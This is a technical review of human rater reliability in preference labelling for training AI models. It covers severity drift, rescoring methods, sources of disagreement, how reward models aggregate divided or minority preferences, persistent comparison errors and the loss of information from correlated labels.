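The researchers checked several possible causes of the fall in agreement. Tweet length had almost no effect. The students worked faster as the project went on, but their speed had already levelled off when agreement fell most. The average run of identical labels grew from 1.4–1.5 to 1.7–1.9, most clearly for two of the students. The longer runs may reflect inattention, but a change in the mix of labels to 60%, 33% and 7% would also produce an average of 1.9.

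The strongest predictor was the time between the first and the last student's label for the same tweet:

| Time between first and last label | Tweets | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Under a minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| Over a day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

The researchers suggest that students who label a tweet at the same time share a context and interpret borderline cases similarly, and that these similarities fade as days pass.

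### Time apart, later batches or joint work

Later batches also had longer gaps. The average gap was under a day in the first two batches and over 20 days in the seventh, which ran into the end of the semester. The study doesn't compare short and long gaps within a batch, so the table could partly reflect other changes during the project, such as pressure from coursework.

By a rough calculation, the order of the batches alone could produce about 0.20 of the 0.27 difference in kappa. Kappa was 0.65 for tweets labelled over a day apart and 0.92 for all the others. If the time between labels had no effect of its own, and the tweets labelled over a day apart were simply those in the last four batches, kappa would be about 0.67 for those tweets and 0.87 for the earlier ones.

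It can't explain the kappa of 0.98 for tweets labelled within a minute, which is well above the average for even the first batch. Those tweets must have had better agreement than others in the same batches. Drift doesn't explain this well either. A student's standard should hardly change within an hour, yet kappa falls from 0.98 to 0.80 once the gap passes a minute, and then stays there for gaps of up to a day.

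If the students worked together, that would better explain why their labels arrived so close together and matched so well. All three labels arrived within a minute for 901 tweets, while only 120 tweets had gaps between a minute and an hour. Students who started together but worked at their own pace would soon have been more than a minute apart. At 15 seconds per tweet, a 10 percent difference in pace adds up to a minute after 40 tweets. According to the paper, the students worked independently and couldn't see each other's labels, but they may still have sat together and talked. A quirk in how the software recorded times could explain the close timing, but not the agreement between labels.

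If the students did confer, the 0.98 is weak evidence of quality, and three such labels give little more information than one. Much of the decline would also need a different explanation. In the extreme case, where all 901 tweets came from the training set and the first three batches, the other tweets from that period would have a kappa of about 0.71, compared with 0.67 in the last four batches. Most of the fall would then come from students who stopped working together. The real split is probably less extreme.

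The paper's main recommendation is to have everyone label each batch within a short window, ideally in shared live sessions. That would probably raise kappa whether or not the labels improved. The paper also suggests having raters relabel a small fixed set at the start of every batch, which is more informative because it compares each rater's answers with their own earlier ones.

### Severity in the many-facet Rasch model

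Testing organisations have long had to separate a severe rater from a weak answer, and many use the many-facet Rasch model to do it. Li, Wang and Xie (2020), in *Cognitive Diagnostic Models for Rater Effects*, write it in terms of the odds of one score against the score just below it:

log[ P(score k) / P(score k − 1) ] = θ − β_k − η_r

Here θ is the quality of the work, β_k is the difficulty of reaching score k, and η_r is the severity of rater r. The formula closely resembles the Bradley-Terry model, but it compares the quality of the work with the difficulty of the score and the severity of the rater instead of with the quality of a competing response. If θ is 1 and β_k is 0, a rater with a severity of 0 who is choosing between the two scores gives the higher one 73 percent of the time. A rater with a severity of 1 gives it half the time.

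In this form, each rater has one severity for the whole project. One extension adds a term for each day, shared by all raters, which captures group drift but not the drift of a single rater. Another gives each rater a separate severity for each day. This is more flexible, but each estimate rests on one day's scores from one rater, and most such models don't account for the fact that a rater's severity probably changes little from one day to the next.

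Uto (2022), in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, builds that link into the model:

severity of rater r on day t ~ Normal(severity of rater r on day t − 1, σ_r)

The model treats a rater's severity as a Markov process, in which the next day's value depends on the current day's value but not on earlier ones. The standard deviation σ_r measures how far rater r's severity typically moves from one day to the next. The estimate for a day with few scores stays close to the estimates for neighbouring days, while the estimate for a day with many scores depends mostly on those scores.

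Uto first tested the model on simulated scores, with essay quality measured in standard deviations. The link between days cut the typical error in estimates of a rater's daily severity from 0.244 to 0.165 when every rater scored every essay, and from 0.40 to 0.28 when only two raters scored each essay. The simulated raters drifted exactly as the model assumes, so gains with real raters may be smaller.

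The better model of drift helped identify which raters had drifted, but it improved the estimates of essay quality much less. With two raters per essay, it reduced the typical error of those estimates from 0.569 to 0.552. Adding a third rater per essay brought the error down to 0.467, so collecting more labels improved the estimates more than modeling drift better did.

### What the model found in real scores

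Uto also recruited ten raters to score 134 essays by Japanese university students over four days. Five more raters followed instructions to score in unusual ways, three of them by changing their severity from day to day. The model recovered all three patterns. For example, the estimated severity of the rater told to become stricter rose from −1.19 to 0.32.

Most of the ten ordinary raters were stable. Rater 4's severity changed the most, rising from −0.94 on the second day to −0.36 on the fourth. In Uto's version of the formula, which multiplies these differences by 1.7, that shift cuts the odds of the higher of two adjacent scores by a factor of about 2.7. Lasting differences between the ordinary raters were larger, with the most lenient averaging −0.97 over the four days and the most severe 0.31.

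Linking the days also improved the model's fit. For the ordinary raters, it improved WAIC, a measure of predictive accuracy that penalises needless flexibility, by 18 points. Letting each rater use the five scores in their own way improved WAIC by 123 points but made the fit slightly worse on a second measure. Uto compared the link only with models that gave each rater a separate severity for each day, so the results favour linking the days over treating them as unrelated. They don't show that a model with constant severity would have done worse for these ten people.

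The study's design also helps detect drift shared by the whole group. Each rater scored the essays in a different random order, so an essay that one rater scored on the first day often reached another on the fourth. If everyone had become stricter, late scores would have been lower than early scores for the same essays. The Setswana students all took the batches in the same order, so a stricter group can't be distinguished from a more negative batch of tweets.

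Severity cancels out when a rater compares two responses, so a developer would have to apply the idea to something else for preference labels. In the Bradley-Terry model extended to include response length, a rater's preference for length could take a new value each week, centred on the previous week's value. Estimating this preference would require enough comparisons each week between responses of clearly different lengths.

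### Rescoring old responses

Testing organisations that reuse a question in a later year often have the new raters rescore a sample of the old answers, a practice called trend scoring. The answers haven't changed, so any change in their scores must come from the scoring. Trend scoring can therefore detect a drift that all raters share, which measuring their agreement within one year would miss.

But Donoghue and Sgammato (2025) explain in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* that the choice of which old answers are rescored can create the appearance of drift. An organisation may pick equal numbers from each score level to include enough rare scores. Some answers received extreme scores by mistake, so scores in the extreme groups tend to move back towards the average on a second scoring.

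An invented case with harm labels shows the size of the problem. Suppose 100 of 1,000 responses are really harmful, and raters flag 80 percent of the harmful ones and 5 percent of the harmless ones. They flag 125 responses, of which 45 are harmless. A year later, raters with exactly the same standard look again at 100 flagged and 100 unflagged responses:

| Old label | Responses chosen | Flagged the second time |
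|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 53 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 7 |
| Total | 200 | 60 |

The number of flags falls from 100 to 60, which makes the raters look far more lenient than before. If the sample had matched the original proportions, with 25 flagged and 175 unflagged responses, the second round would also have produced about 25 flags.

Donoghue and Sgammato address this by using second scores from the first occasion. Suppose another rater had independently checked some of the flagged responses in the first year and flagged 53 percent of them. A rate of 53 percent a year later would then not be a sign of drift. They make this comparison separately for each original score and combine the results.

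In simulations, the usual paired test raised far too many false alarms when the sample had equal numbers of responses from each score level. The corrected tests raised false alarms about 2 percent of the time or less on average, below the intended 5 percent. They detected large shifts almost every time, but were weaker on moderate shifts when the sample had only 50 responses. The correction lets an organisation oversample rare scores, as the National Assessment of Educational Progress, an American testing programme, does partly to find out where raters misapply the rules. However, somebody must collect the second scores at the start, because later raters may already have drifted.

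Rescoring sometimes finds almost no change. Hata and colleagues had new crowd workers rescore 15,000 image descriptions and answers six months after the first round, with three workers voting on each. The new majority matched the old one 99.3 percent of the time. Much of that match would occur by chance because most of the items were correct, but the result is still good evidence against a large shift in the pool's standard on a simple factual task. It doesn't show whether any individual drifted, because the second round used different workers.

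### Checks against expert scores

Another way to detect shared drift is to mix responses that experts have already scored into the raters' work. Palermo (2022), in *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts*, analysed 644,670 such checks on 1,329 raters, who scored short written answers in American school tests from 0 to 2. The raters couldn't tell the checks from ordinary work. Their scores differed from the expert score by 0.15 points on average, equivalent to about one score in seven being wrong by a point.

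Accuracy did not change for the group as a whole. The estimated trend was less than 0.001 points per day, or less than 0.03 over a month. Individual raters' accuracy varied from day to day, and the model fitted much better when each rater had a separate trend. With so many scores, however, even small differences in trend would improve the fit, and Palermo's rounded estimates don't show how large the differences were. Lasting differences between raters accounted for about 3 percent of the variance in accuracy, compared with 22 percent for differences between the answers they scored.

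These raters had to pass a qualifying test, and supervisors used the hidden checks to find raters who were making errors and give them feedback. The study is therefore better evidence that a monitored group can stay accurate than that an unmonitored one will. Palermo also measured the size of each error but not its direction, so a rater who went from half a point too strict on average to half a point too lenient could look equally accurate throughout.

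This method only partly works for developers who collect preferences. Expert answers can reveal drift in how raters judge factual errors or clear breaches of the guidelines. For a question such as whether the rice answer should be short, expert answers would show only whether raters had moved away from the experts, who may have drifted too.

### Practice and changing interpretations

Some drift is improvement. In Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues' *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), 25 people looked for 20 techniques of social influence, such as flattery, in AI-written dialogues. They included psychologists and communication experts as well as teachers, parents and adolescents. Each person labelled 30 dialogues, then about 175 others over two weeks, and finally the original 30 again from scratch.

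The raters became more confident and faster, with the average time per dialogue falling from 6.6 to 5.9 minutes. They kept an average of only 65 percent of their labels for each technique. Agreement between raters, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose only from 0.319 to 0.327, which was not a statistically significant change. It rose slightly more among the experts, from 0.383 to 0.405, and not at all among the others.

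Most of this drift doesn't show in the totals, since the raters assigned 1,821 technique labels in the first round and 1,816 in the last. But they kept the label "liking" only 41 percent of the time, often replacing it with "labeling", which became 46 percent more common overall. Markiewicz and colleagues think the raters were replacing broad, intuitive categories with more specific ones. If so, the raters changed how they read the guidelines, possibly for the better, but there were no correct answers to check the change against.

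The best evidence that the labels improved over time comes from AI models that learned from them. Given 30 labelled dialogues as examples, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.521 on dialogues from the middle round with early labels and 0.536 with late ones. A smaller model scored 0.007 higher when fine-tuned on the late labels. The gains nearly vanished when two of the five raters, instead of three, were enough to count a technique as present.

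Even the gain of 0.015 may not reflect better labels. The team held a session to answer the raters' questions between the first and middle rounds. The late labels may therefore have matched the test labels better only because the raters had heard the same clarifications. Holding the session before the first round, or giving it to only half of the raters, would help separate the effect of practice from the effect of the answers.

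## Disagreement between raters: error, interpretation and values

Raters who never tired or drifted would still disagree with one another, and early papers on preference training reported how often. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, raters picking the best of four texts matched a researcher's choice 44 percent of the time on a sentiment task and 38 percent of the time on summaries. Random choices would match 25 percent of the time on either task.

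Raters in the OpenAI project described in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) mostly compared pairs of summaries, and two raters choosing at random would agree on half of the pairs. The raters agreed with each other on 72 percent. On a subset that researchers had also labelled, researchers agreed with each other 73 percent of the time and with raters 77 percent. InstructGPT's main raters agreed with each other 72.6 percent of the time, and Ouyang and colleagues reported 77.3 percent among the second group, although it had not taken the screening test. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports lower agreement, about 63 percent, between Anthropic's researchers and crowd workers whom they had not selected for agreement.

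Newer agreement rates vary at least as much. In *TaP* (2025), raters agreed on nearly 80 percent of 300 comparisons. For *Reward Lightning* (2026), a project on video generation, developers calibrated raters in repeated rounds until their agreement levelled off. Kappa on 1,000 pairs of videos was then 0.68, which would mean 84 percent agreement if either video were equally likely to win. Agreement was much lower in *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), where 468 crowd workers assessed 900 responses and alpha between one worker's score and the average of the others was only 0.32. It was nearly perfect in *PairPref* (2026), where two annotators judged whether a user's stated preference applied to a situation and agreed 99.25 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.985.

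Much of this variation comes from the task. Researchers on the 2020 summary project agreed on about 65 percent of the hardest pairs and 80 percent of the easiest. In *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, agreement was 70 percent when raters judged helpfulness and 86 percent when they judged harmlessness.

Cleaning can also raise agreement figures, as with HelpSteer3-Preference. HelpSteer2, a preference dataset from NVIDIA, has a weighted kappa of 0.389 when all the labels count. Wang and colleagues list 0.878 for HelpSteer2-Preference, a related dataset that its developers cleaned in the same way. Cleaning may not explain the whole gap, because the first figure uses differences between separate scores and the second uses direct comparisons.

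### Telling mistakes from readings and values

Suppose the guideline is to "choose the more helpful response", and Ana and Ben again disagree about the two answers on rice. Ana may have missed a false claim in the longer answer, a mistake she would accept once Ben pointed it out. Or she may think "helpful" includes answering the user's next question, while Ben thinks it means answering only the question asked. A clearer guideline would settle that difference in interpretation. But if the guideline is to pick the answer they would want themselves, they may both understand it and still choose differently because they want different things. "Values" here includes taste as well as morality.

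| What the developer does | Mistake | Different readings | Different values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks the same raters again | Disagreement often disappears | It remains | It remains |
| Points out facts that a rater missed | It disappears | It remains | It remains |
| Clarifies the instructions | It remains | It disappears | It remains |
| Looks at each rater's other answers | Little pattern | A pattern wherever the unclear wording applies | A pattern across related issues, even with new wording |

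Asking again gives a number as well as a verdict. If a rater's two answers are independent apart from that rater's own preference, then for any pair of responses

agreement with oneself − agreement with another rater = 2 × variance between raters in the chance of choosing A

If all raters have the same preferences, they agree with each other as often as they agree with their own earlier choices. Lasting differences in interpretation or values make these two rates differ. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people agreed with their own earlier choices only 68 percent of the time, so agreement of about 70 percent between raters does not by itself imply any lasting disagreement. Subtracting one rate from the other is valid only if both come from the same queries.

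When each rater answers only once, agreement rates can't show whether raters disagree because of errors or because they have different preferences. In the summary project, taking the majority of three labels raised agreement with researchers from 72 to 77 percent. If everyone, including the researchers, made independent errors at the same rate, the majority would agree with researchers about 78 percent of the time. But preferences that varied independently between raters would produce the same figure. Even this check isn't possible with many open datasets, because each rater labelled a different set of responses, as *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) points out.

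When researchers who compared summaries discussed their comparisons with each other, their agreement rose to about 95 percent. Most of their disagreements were therefore probably mistakes or different readings, though people also give way in discussion, and these were colleagues with a common goal. Asking them again in private would have shown whether they had changed their minds.

Evidence also points to lasting differences in raters' values. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) reviews research in which raters' moral values influenced their judgments of offensive language more than their region or culture did. On less socially charged tasks, such as judging word similarity, demographic traits did not consistently explain disagreement. Nationality or age is therefore a poor substitute for a rater's own answers.

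Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) looked for value differences directly in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* by asking 15,000 people in five countries to choose among four responses to everyday prompts. For most prompts, two responses leaned towards opposite ends of a value scale, such as religious tradition versus secular reason, and a third was balanced. In every country, most people's choices averaged near the middle, but substantial numbers of people fell clearly towards each end.

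Each person saw only 20 prompts, spread over several scales, so people's averages would vary by chance even if everyone had the same values. Researchers could separate chance from differences in values by checking whether people who chose traditional responses in half of the prompts also did so in the other half. In the same study, 21 language models rarely produced traditional responses unless prompted for variety. Ordinary preference datasets would therefore miss much of this disagreement, because raters can't choose responses they aren't shown.

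### Changing the format but not the raters

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, changed the task while keeping the items and raters the same. They recruited 33 graduate students to judge 720 pairs of responses from Anthropic's preference data, with two students per pair. Each student scored responses one at a time from 1 to 5, and at another time compared the same responses in pairs, with "no preference" as an option. The students judged "quality", which the instructions left undefined to allow for personal interpretation.

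The format made little difference to how much the students agreed. They gave the same verdict on 59 percent of direct comparisons (kappa 0.40), and their separate scores implied the same verdict on 54 percent (kappa 0.38). The students chose opposite responses in 19 percent of the direct comparisons, and the other mismatches involved "no preference".

Only about a quarter of the items with large disagreements between the students in one format also had them in the other. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that few items are ambiguous in themselves and that disagreement depends more on the design of the task.

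That conclusion is less secure than it looks. Differences in severity, for example, affect only the single scores. Two labels are also a weak measure of whether an item is ambiguous. If half of the items were ambiguous and two students clashed on each of those 24 percent of the time, about 12 percent of all items would show a clash, which is close to the study's rates of 10 and 13 percent. If the students then repeated the task in the same format with fresh errors, only 24 percent of the items that clashed the first time would clash again. The study had no such repeat as a baseline.

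In Dsouza and Kovatchev's study, the same student's verdicts in the two formats agreed with a kappa of 0.50, compared with 0.38 to 0.40 between two students using the same format. Changing the student therefore altered the verdict more than changing the format did. Agreement across formats is the weaker of the two, as Dsouza and Kovatchev describe it, only after they remove the items on which students disagreed, which automatically raises agreement between students. Because the instructions were so open, the lasting differences between students could be differences in interpretation or in values.

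### How often disagreement has a visible cause

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied HelpSteer2 and MultiPref, a dataset with four raters for each of 10,000 comparisons. They counted a pair as diverging if raters chose opposite responses and at least one rater had more than a slight preference. This was true of 39 percent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2. Three of the researchers then read 50 diverging pairs from each dataset and noted the likely causes, often more than one per pair. The most common were:

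| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length or amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |

Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that more than 75 percent of disagreements involve matters such as taste or an unclear prompt, and that most reflect individual preferences rather than mistakes by raters. But they inferred the causes from the responses without asking the raters. Most pairs of responses differ in length or layout, so the researchers could easily have attributed a disagreement caused by a misclick to length. Their list of causes has no category for raters' slips, because its "errors" category covers only errors in the responses. Reading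 a sample of pairs on which raters agreed would have shown how often the same features appear without causing disagreement.

The number of diverging pairs is not strong evidence against slips either. Four raters who each erred independently 16 percent of the time would not all agree on about half of all pairs. Slips are a less likely explanation where raters strongly preferred opposite responses, which happened in 11 percent of MultiPref pairs and 15 percent of HelpSteer2 pairs.

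### What one reward model learns from a divided group

If 60 percent of labels favour response A, the Bradley-Terry model fits a reward gap of 0.41, whether the raters are divided or all slightly prefer A. Many developers also discard the size of the split by replacing the labels on each pair with the majority verdict, which turns 60–40 into 100–0.

Training a reward model on every label should produce only a small gap between the rewards for two responses when raters disagree about which is better. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested this with 500 new pairs from each dataset and found that the gaps were about as large when raters disagreed as when they agreed. A language model trained on such rewards would learn to give an answer that only some raters preferred as confidently as one that everyone liked.

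With more than two responses, the ranking can also depend on which responses the developer included. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, build on an earlier result that standard training ranks responses by their Borda count. A response's Borda count is the share of raters who would choose it over another response drawn at random from the dataset.

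In one of the paper's examples, half of the users give response X a reward of 6 and response Y a reward of 1, while the other half give X a 3 and Y a 9. Y has the higher average, 5 against 4.5, and also wins slightly more comparisons. The developer then adds response Z, which everyone gives a reward of 2, and X's Borda count becomes 62 percent and Y's 55 percent. Nobody has changed their mind about X or Y, but X moves ahead because every user prefers it to Z, while only half prefer Y to Z.

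Shirali and colleagues also estimated rewards for political groups from 1,519 opinion survey questions. Changing how often each answer appeared in comparisons could alter the Borda ranking of the answers for 306 questions, and the top answer for 136.

### A strong minority preference that disappears

Suppose response A contains a joke and response B does not. Most users like the joke a little, but a minority find it insulting:

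| Group | Share of users | Reward gap in favour of A | Chance of a label for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 80% | 1 | 73% |
| Minority | 20% | −6 | 0.2% |
| Everyone | 100% | −0.4 on average | 58.5% |

B has the higher average reward, because the minority's dislike outweighs the majority's mild preference. But A gets 58.5 percent of the labels, so a reward model trained on them scores A 0.34 higher than B. If the penalty for moving away from the earlier language model has a weight of 0.1, training with this reward model multiplies the odds of producing A instead of B by about 31, whereas training on the true average reward would divide those odds by 55.

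Each label counts once, however strong the preference behind it, so the minority's strength of feeling is lost. If the minority's gap were −3 instead of −6, the average would favour A by 0.2, but A's share of the labels would rise only from 58.5 to 59.4 percent.

More labels would not show whether A or B has the higher average reward. If every user preferred A by 0.34, A would get 58.5 percent of the labels, the same share as in the divided group. The two anonymous datasets would look the same, even though the average reward is higher for A in the united group and for B in the divided group.

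Shirali and colleagues prove that when there are at least two responses and two types of user, no algorithm can reliably use anonymous comparisons to rank responses by average reward. The result holds for Bradley-Terry and any other model in which the chance of choosing a response changes continuously with the reward gap.

One of their proofs dilutes a group with people who have no preference. Suppose the original members become one person in a thousand, and their rewards become a thousand times larger. The average rewards keep the same order and the same gaps, but 99.9 percent of the labels are now random. A group with the opposite ranking can be diluted in the same way. For any fixed number of labels, enough dilution makes the two datasets practically indistinguishable, so no algorithm can reliably recover both rankings.

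Rewards that large are unrealistic, but the joke example needs only ordinary ones. Neither example shows how often the problem matters in practice. In a simulation with three types of user, who preferred long, short and medium-length text, a standard reward model trained on anonymous labels still agreed with the average reward on 89.6 percent of test pairs.

### What names add

Two labels per rater are enough to tell the united group from the divided one, as long as each label is linked to its rater. If each rater compares A and B twice, the two answers match 68 percent of the time in the divided group and 51 percent in the united one. Shirali and colleagues use linked labels to estimate how much reward gaps vary between users, then correct the training for that variation.

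The correction is approximate and can fail when a small group has extreme preferences. For the joke, it would move A's lead from 0.34 to about 0.55, further from the true average of −0.4, because it accounts for how spread out preferences are but not for how lopsided they are.

An exact method is to form a panel with one member of each type and use only unanimous verdicts. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of a unanimous verdict for A against one for B equal the sum of the members' reward gaps. For a panel of four majority users and one minority user, this sum is −2, so unanimous verdicts for B are about seven times as common as those for A. Dividing the sum by five gives the correct average of −0.4. But only about 6 in 1,000 such panels would be unanimous, so each usable verdict would require about 840 labels.

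Shirali and colleagues prove that this waste is unavoidable for a broad class of methods that train the language model directly on comparisons. With more than three types of user, any such method that is guaranteed to find the best policy with enough data must discard the labels from every panel whose raters disagree. Learning a separate reward for each type and averaging them would use all the labels, if the developer knows each rater's type.

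Averaging also assumes that a reward gap measures how much someone cares, but labels show only how consistently a person chooses. A careful rater with a trivial preference can have a larger gap than a careless rater with a strong one, and so count for more in the average.

### When disagreement is noise

Whether a developer should want the average at all depends on what the raters are there to do. Coyne separates three roles: extending the designers' judgment, supplying evidence, and exercising authority on the public's behalf. Evidence can concern either a fact or public opinion, and the difference matters for disagreement:

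| Role | Suitable raters | Lasting disagreement | Combining the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the designers would | Noise | One verdict, which designers may overrule |
| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | Usually noise | Usually one verdict |
| Evidence about public opinion | Usually a representative sample | Information | The share on each side |
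| Authority | A random, representative sample | Information | A rule that is fair to those who lose |

A misclick is an error in every role. The roles differ over disagreements that would survive a second asking.

Coyne classes InstructGPT as extension because its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. They also used 75 percent agreement with their own labels as a rough cut-off when choosing raters. Under extension, the users who find the joke insulting are right if the designers would agree with them and wrong otherwise, no matter how many of them there are.

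A majority vote removes much of raters' independent error when they are judging a matter of fact. But when the developer wants to know how public opinion divides, a majority vote discards that information. In that case, high agreement is no sign of quality, and removing or down-weighting dissenting raters would distort the result.

Under the authority model, A might win legitimately even though B has the higher average reward. Coyne notes that people often accept majority rule as a fair way to settle disputes, particularly when those who lose one vote might win others. A minority that lost every time would have a stronger complaint. Shirali and colleagues also accept that how to combine preferences is a social question, and that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight.

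Instructions often leave unclear whose standards raters should apply. InstructGPT's raters had to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which they could judge by company policy, community standards or their own standards. Coyne suggests that such vagueness may partly explain low agreement. A developer could test this by giving raters randomly assigned instructions to judge by company policy, by what most people would prefer, or by their own preferences.

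Coyne recommends splitting a judgment into parts and choosing a role for each. For the answers about rice, food scientists could check the claim about toxins, and a representative sample of users could say how long they want the answer to be.

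## What correlated errors do to the bounds

When errors are not independent, a developer either needs more queries to reach the desired accuracy or cannot reach it with any number of queries, depending on which assumption fails.

Unequal error rates do the least harm. Suppose half of the raters err on 5 percent of queries and the other half on 27 percent, but all errors are independent. A label from a randomly chosen rater is then wrong 16 percent of the time and carries about 0.37 bits, so the bounds for an error rate of 16 percent still hold. A developer who knew which raters were careless could do better, because a careful rater's label carries 0.71 bits and a careless rater's 0.16, or 0.44 on average. Ignoring the difference requires about 19 percent more queries. Fatigue that only adds random slips doesn't change the form of the bound either, but if it raises the error rate from 10 to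 22 percent, the majority formula requires about twice as many repeats.

### Errors that return with the query

The sorting bounds are for algorithms that can repeat a query until the majority answer is reliable. *Optimal Sorting with Persistent Comparison Errors* (Geissmann, Leucci and colleagues, 2018) studies the case in which repetition is useless because the same pair always produces the same answer, right or wrong. *Noisy Sorting Without Resampling* (Braverman and Mossel, 2007) gives the example of experts who compare items by importance, with one expert for each pair. In both papers, each pair's answer is fixed and is wrong with some probability p, independently of the other pairs.

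No method can then reliably find the perfect order. If two responses are neighbours in the true order, every other response is either better than both or worse than both, so only a direct comparison can show which of the two is better, and that comparison is wrong with probability p.

Ten responses form five separate pairs of neighbours, so with p = 0.16 the chance of ordering all ten correctly is at most 0.84⁵, or 42 percent. Among 1,000 responses, a developer should expect to reverse at least 80 of the 500 such pairs, even after querying all 499,500 possible pairs. Each reversed pair adds at least two positions of error, for an expected total of at least 160.

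Responses that are far apart are easier to order, because comparisons with the responses between them also supply evidence. A response would have to win at least half of its comparisons with the ten better responses above it to look as if it belongs ten places higher. If each comparison has a probability p = 0.16 of being wrong, that happens about 1.3 percent of the time for ten places and 0.04 percent of the time for 20.

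Braverman and Mossel proved that the ranking that contradicts the fewest answers is close to the true one. With high probability, its largest error for a list of n responses is of order log n positions, and its errors add up to order n. *An Optimal Sorting Algorithm for Persistent Random Comparison Faults*, a later paper by Geissmann's team, proves that no algorithm can guarantee smaller orders of error. Large displacements are rare, but a longer list has more chances for one, so the largest error grows slowly with n, roughly doubling when the list grows from 1,000 responses to a million. The total error grows in proportion to the list, so the average error per response does not shrink to zero as the list gets longer.

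Order n log n queries are enough to reach this accuracy, the same order as when errors are independent. But persistent errors limit how accurate the ranking can be, no matter how many queries are made.

The theorems are better evidence of how errors grow than of how large they are. The later paper's method is fast when p is below one quarter, but its proven bound on the expected error of a single response is about five million positions or more, which is uninformative for a list of 1,000. Braverman and Mossel's method has better accuracy in principle than in practice, because with p = 0.16 the proven bound on its running time is n raised to a power of about half a million.

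A rater repeats a wrong answer when it reflects a settled view or a lasting misreading. If the developer wants labels that match designers who like long answers, Ben will give the same wrong label on the rice query every time. A dataset also has only one fixed answer per pair if each pair goes to one rater once. Most raters sometimes change their answer to the same query, and repeating the query removes only the part of their error that changes.

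The sorting model's assumption that errors are independent between pairs is also optimistic for human raters. Ben's taste for short answers affects every pair in which the lengths differ. If it leads him to choose a short response over a better one, comparisons with the responses that belong between them can't correct the mistake, because the short response beats many of those for the same reason. The short response could end up hundreds of places too high.

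### Many labels from few raters

To measure the harm from such habits, suppose R raters give m labels each, or n = Rm in total. The developer averages a number computed from each label, such as how strongly it favours the longer response. Each number has variance σ², and any two from the same rater have correlation ρ. Numbers from different raters are independent.

The variance of one rater's total is the sum of m variances, each σ², and m(m − 1) covariances, each ρσ². Dividing by m² gives the variance of that rater's average, and averaging over R raters divides it by R:

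variance of the overall average = (σ²/n) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With independent labels, the variance would be σ²/n. The correlated labels therefore carry as much information as a smaller number of independent ones:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Survey statisticians call the denominator the design effect. If 40 raters give 2,500 labels each and ρ is 0.01, the design effect is 1 + 2,499 × 0.01, or about 26, so the 100,000 labels carry as much information as about 3,850 independent ones. The reduction is this large because each label is correlated with 2,499 others, even though a correlation of 0.01 is almost impossible to notice between any two.

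| Raters | Labels per rater | Total labels | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 250 | 10,000 | 2,865 |
| 40 | 2,500 | 100,000 | 3,848 |
| 40 | 25,000 | 1,000,000 | 3,984 |
| 400 | 250 | 100,000 | 28,653 |

However many labels the 40 raters give, the effective sample size stays below R/ρ, or 4,000. Each rater can contribute at most 1/ρ, or 100. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) rearranges the formula to give the number of labels needed from a single group of correlated judgments to match n₀ independent ones:

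labels needed = n₀(1 − ρ) / (1 − n₀ρ)

If one rater supplies all the labels and the correlation ρ between any two of that rater's errors is 0.01, it takes 99 labels to match 50 independent ones and 891 to match 90. No number of labels from that rater can match 100 independent ones.

Uneven workloads increase the loss. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (Noonan, 2026) uses a standard correction that replaces m with the sum of the squared workloads divided by the total number of labels. If four of the 40 raters gave half of the labels and the other 36 shared the rest equally, this value would be 6,944 instead of 2,500, and the effective sample size would fall to about 1,420. The correction assumes that raters' workloads are unrelated to how they judge, which may not be true if the fastest raters also skim.

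### How large the correlation might be

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that nobody has directly measured this correlation among RLHF raters. The nearest large body of evidence comes from surveys, where people questioned by the same interviewer tend to give slightly correlated answers. *The anchoring method*, a paper on interviewer effects in Statistics Canada's journal, reports average correlations between 0.002 and 0.02 across nine telephone surveys. *Interviewer effects on abortion reporting* gives a range of 0.01 to 0.12 for face-to-face surveys, with most values below 0.02. In the invented project, a correlation of 0.002 would reduce the effective sample size to about 16,700, and 0.02 would reduce it to about 1,960.

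One rater's votes may well be more correlated than the answers one interviewer records, because raters give their own opinions and interviewers record other people's. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* provides some evidence from preferences between stories. In 12 of its 18 comparisons, votes varied more with the rater than with the pair of stories. For overall preference, the correlation between votes on the same pair was 0.030. A correlation of a few hundredths between one rater's votes is therefore plausible for a task this subjective, though the study was small.

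Analysts easily overlook such small correlations. *The anchoring method* cites a review of more than 1,000 papers based on a large American health survey. The reviewers found no evidence that a substantial share of the papers had accounted for interviewer effects, although these effects increased the variance of some estimates at least tenfold.

An analysis can also overestimate ρ by counting real differences between items as shared error. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), which applies the same formula to AI models that judge one item repeatedly, avoids this by measuring correlation separately for correct and incorrect responses. If it combined them, a model that always accepted correct responses and always rejected incorrect ones would appear to have highly correlated errors, even though it made none.

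### Why the loss depends on the quantity

The effective sample size of 3,850 applies only to quantities that a rater's habits bias in one direction. One example is a reward model's weight on length, which Ben's preference for short answers tends to lower throughout his 2,500 labels.

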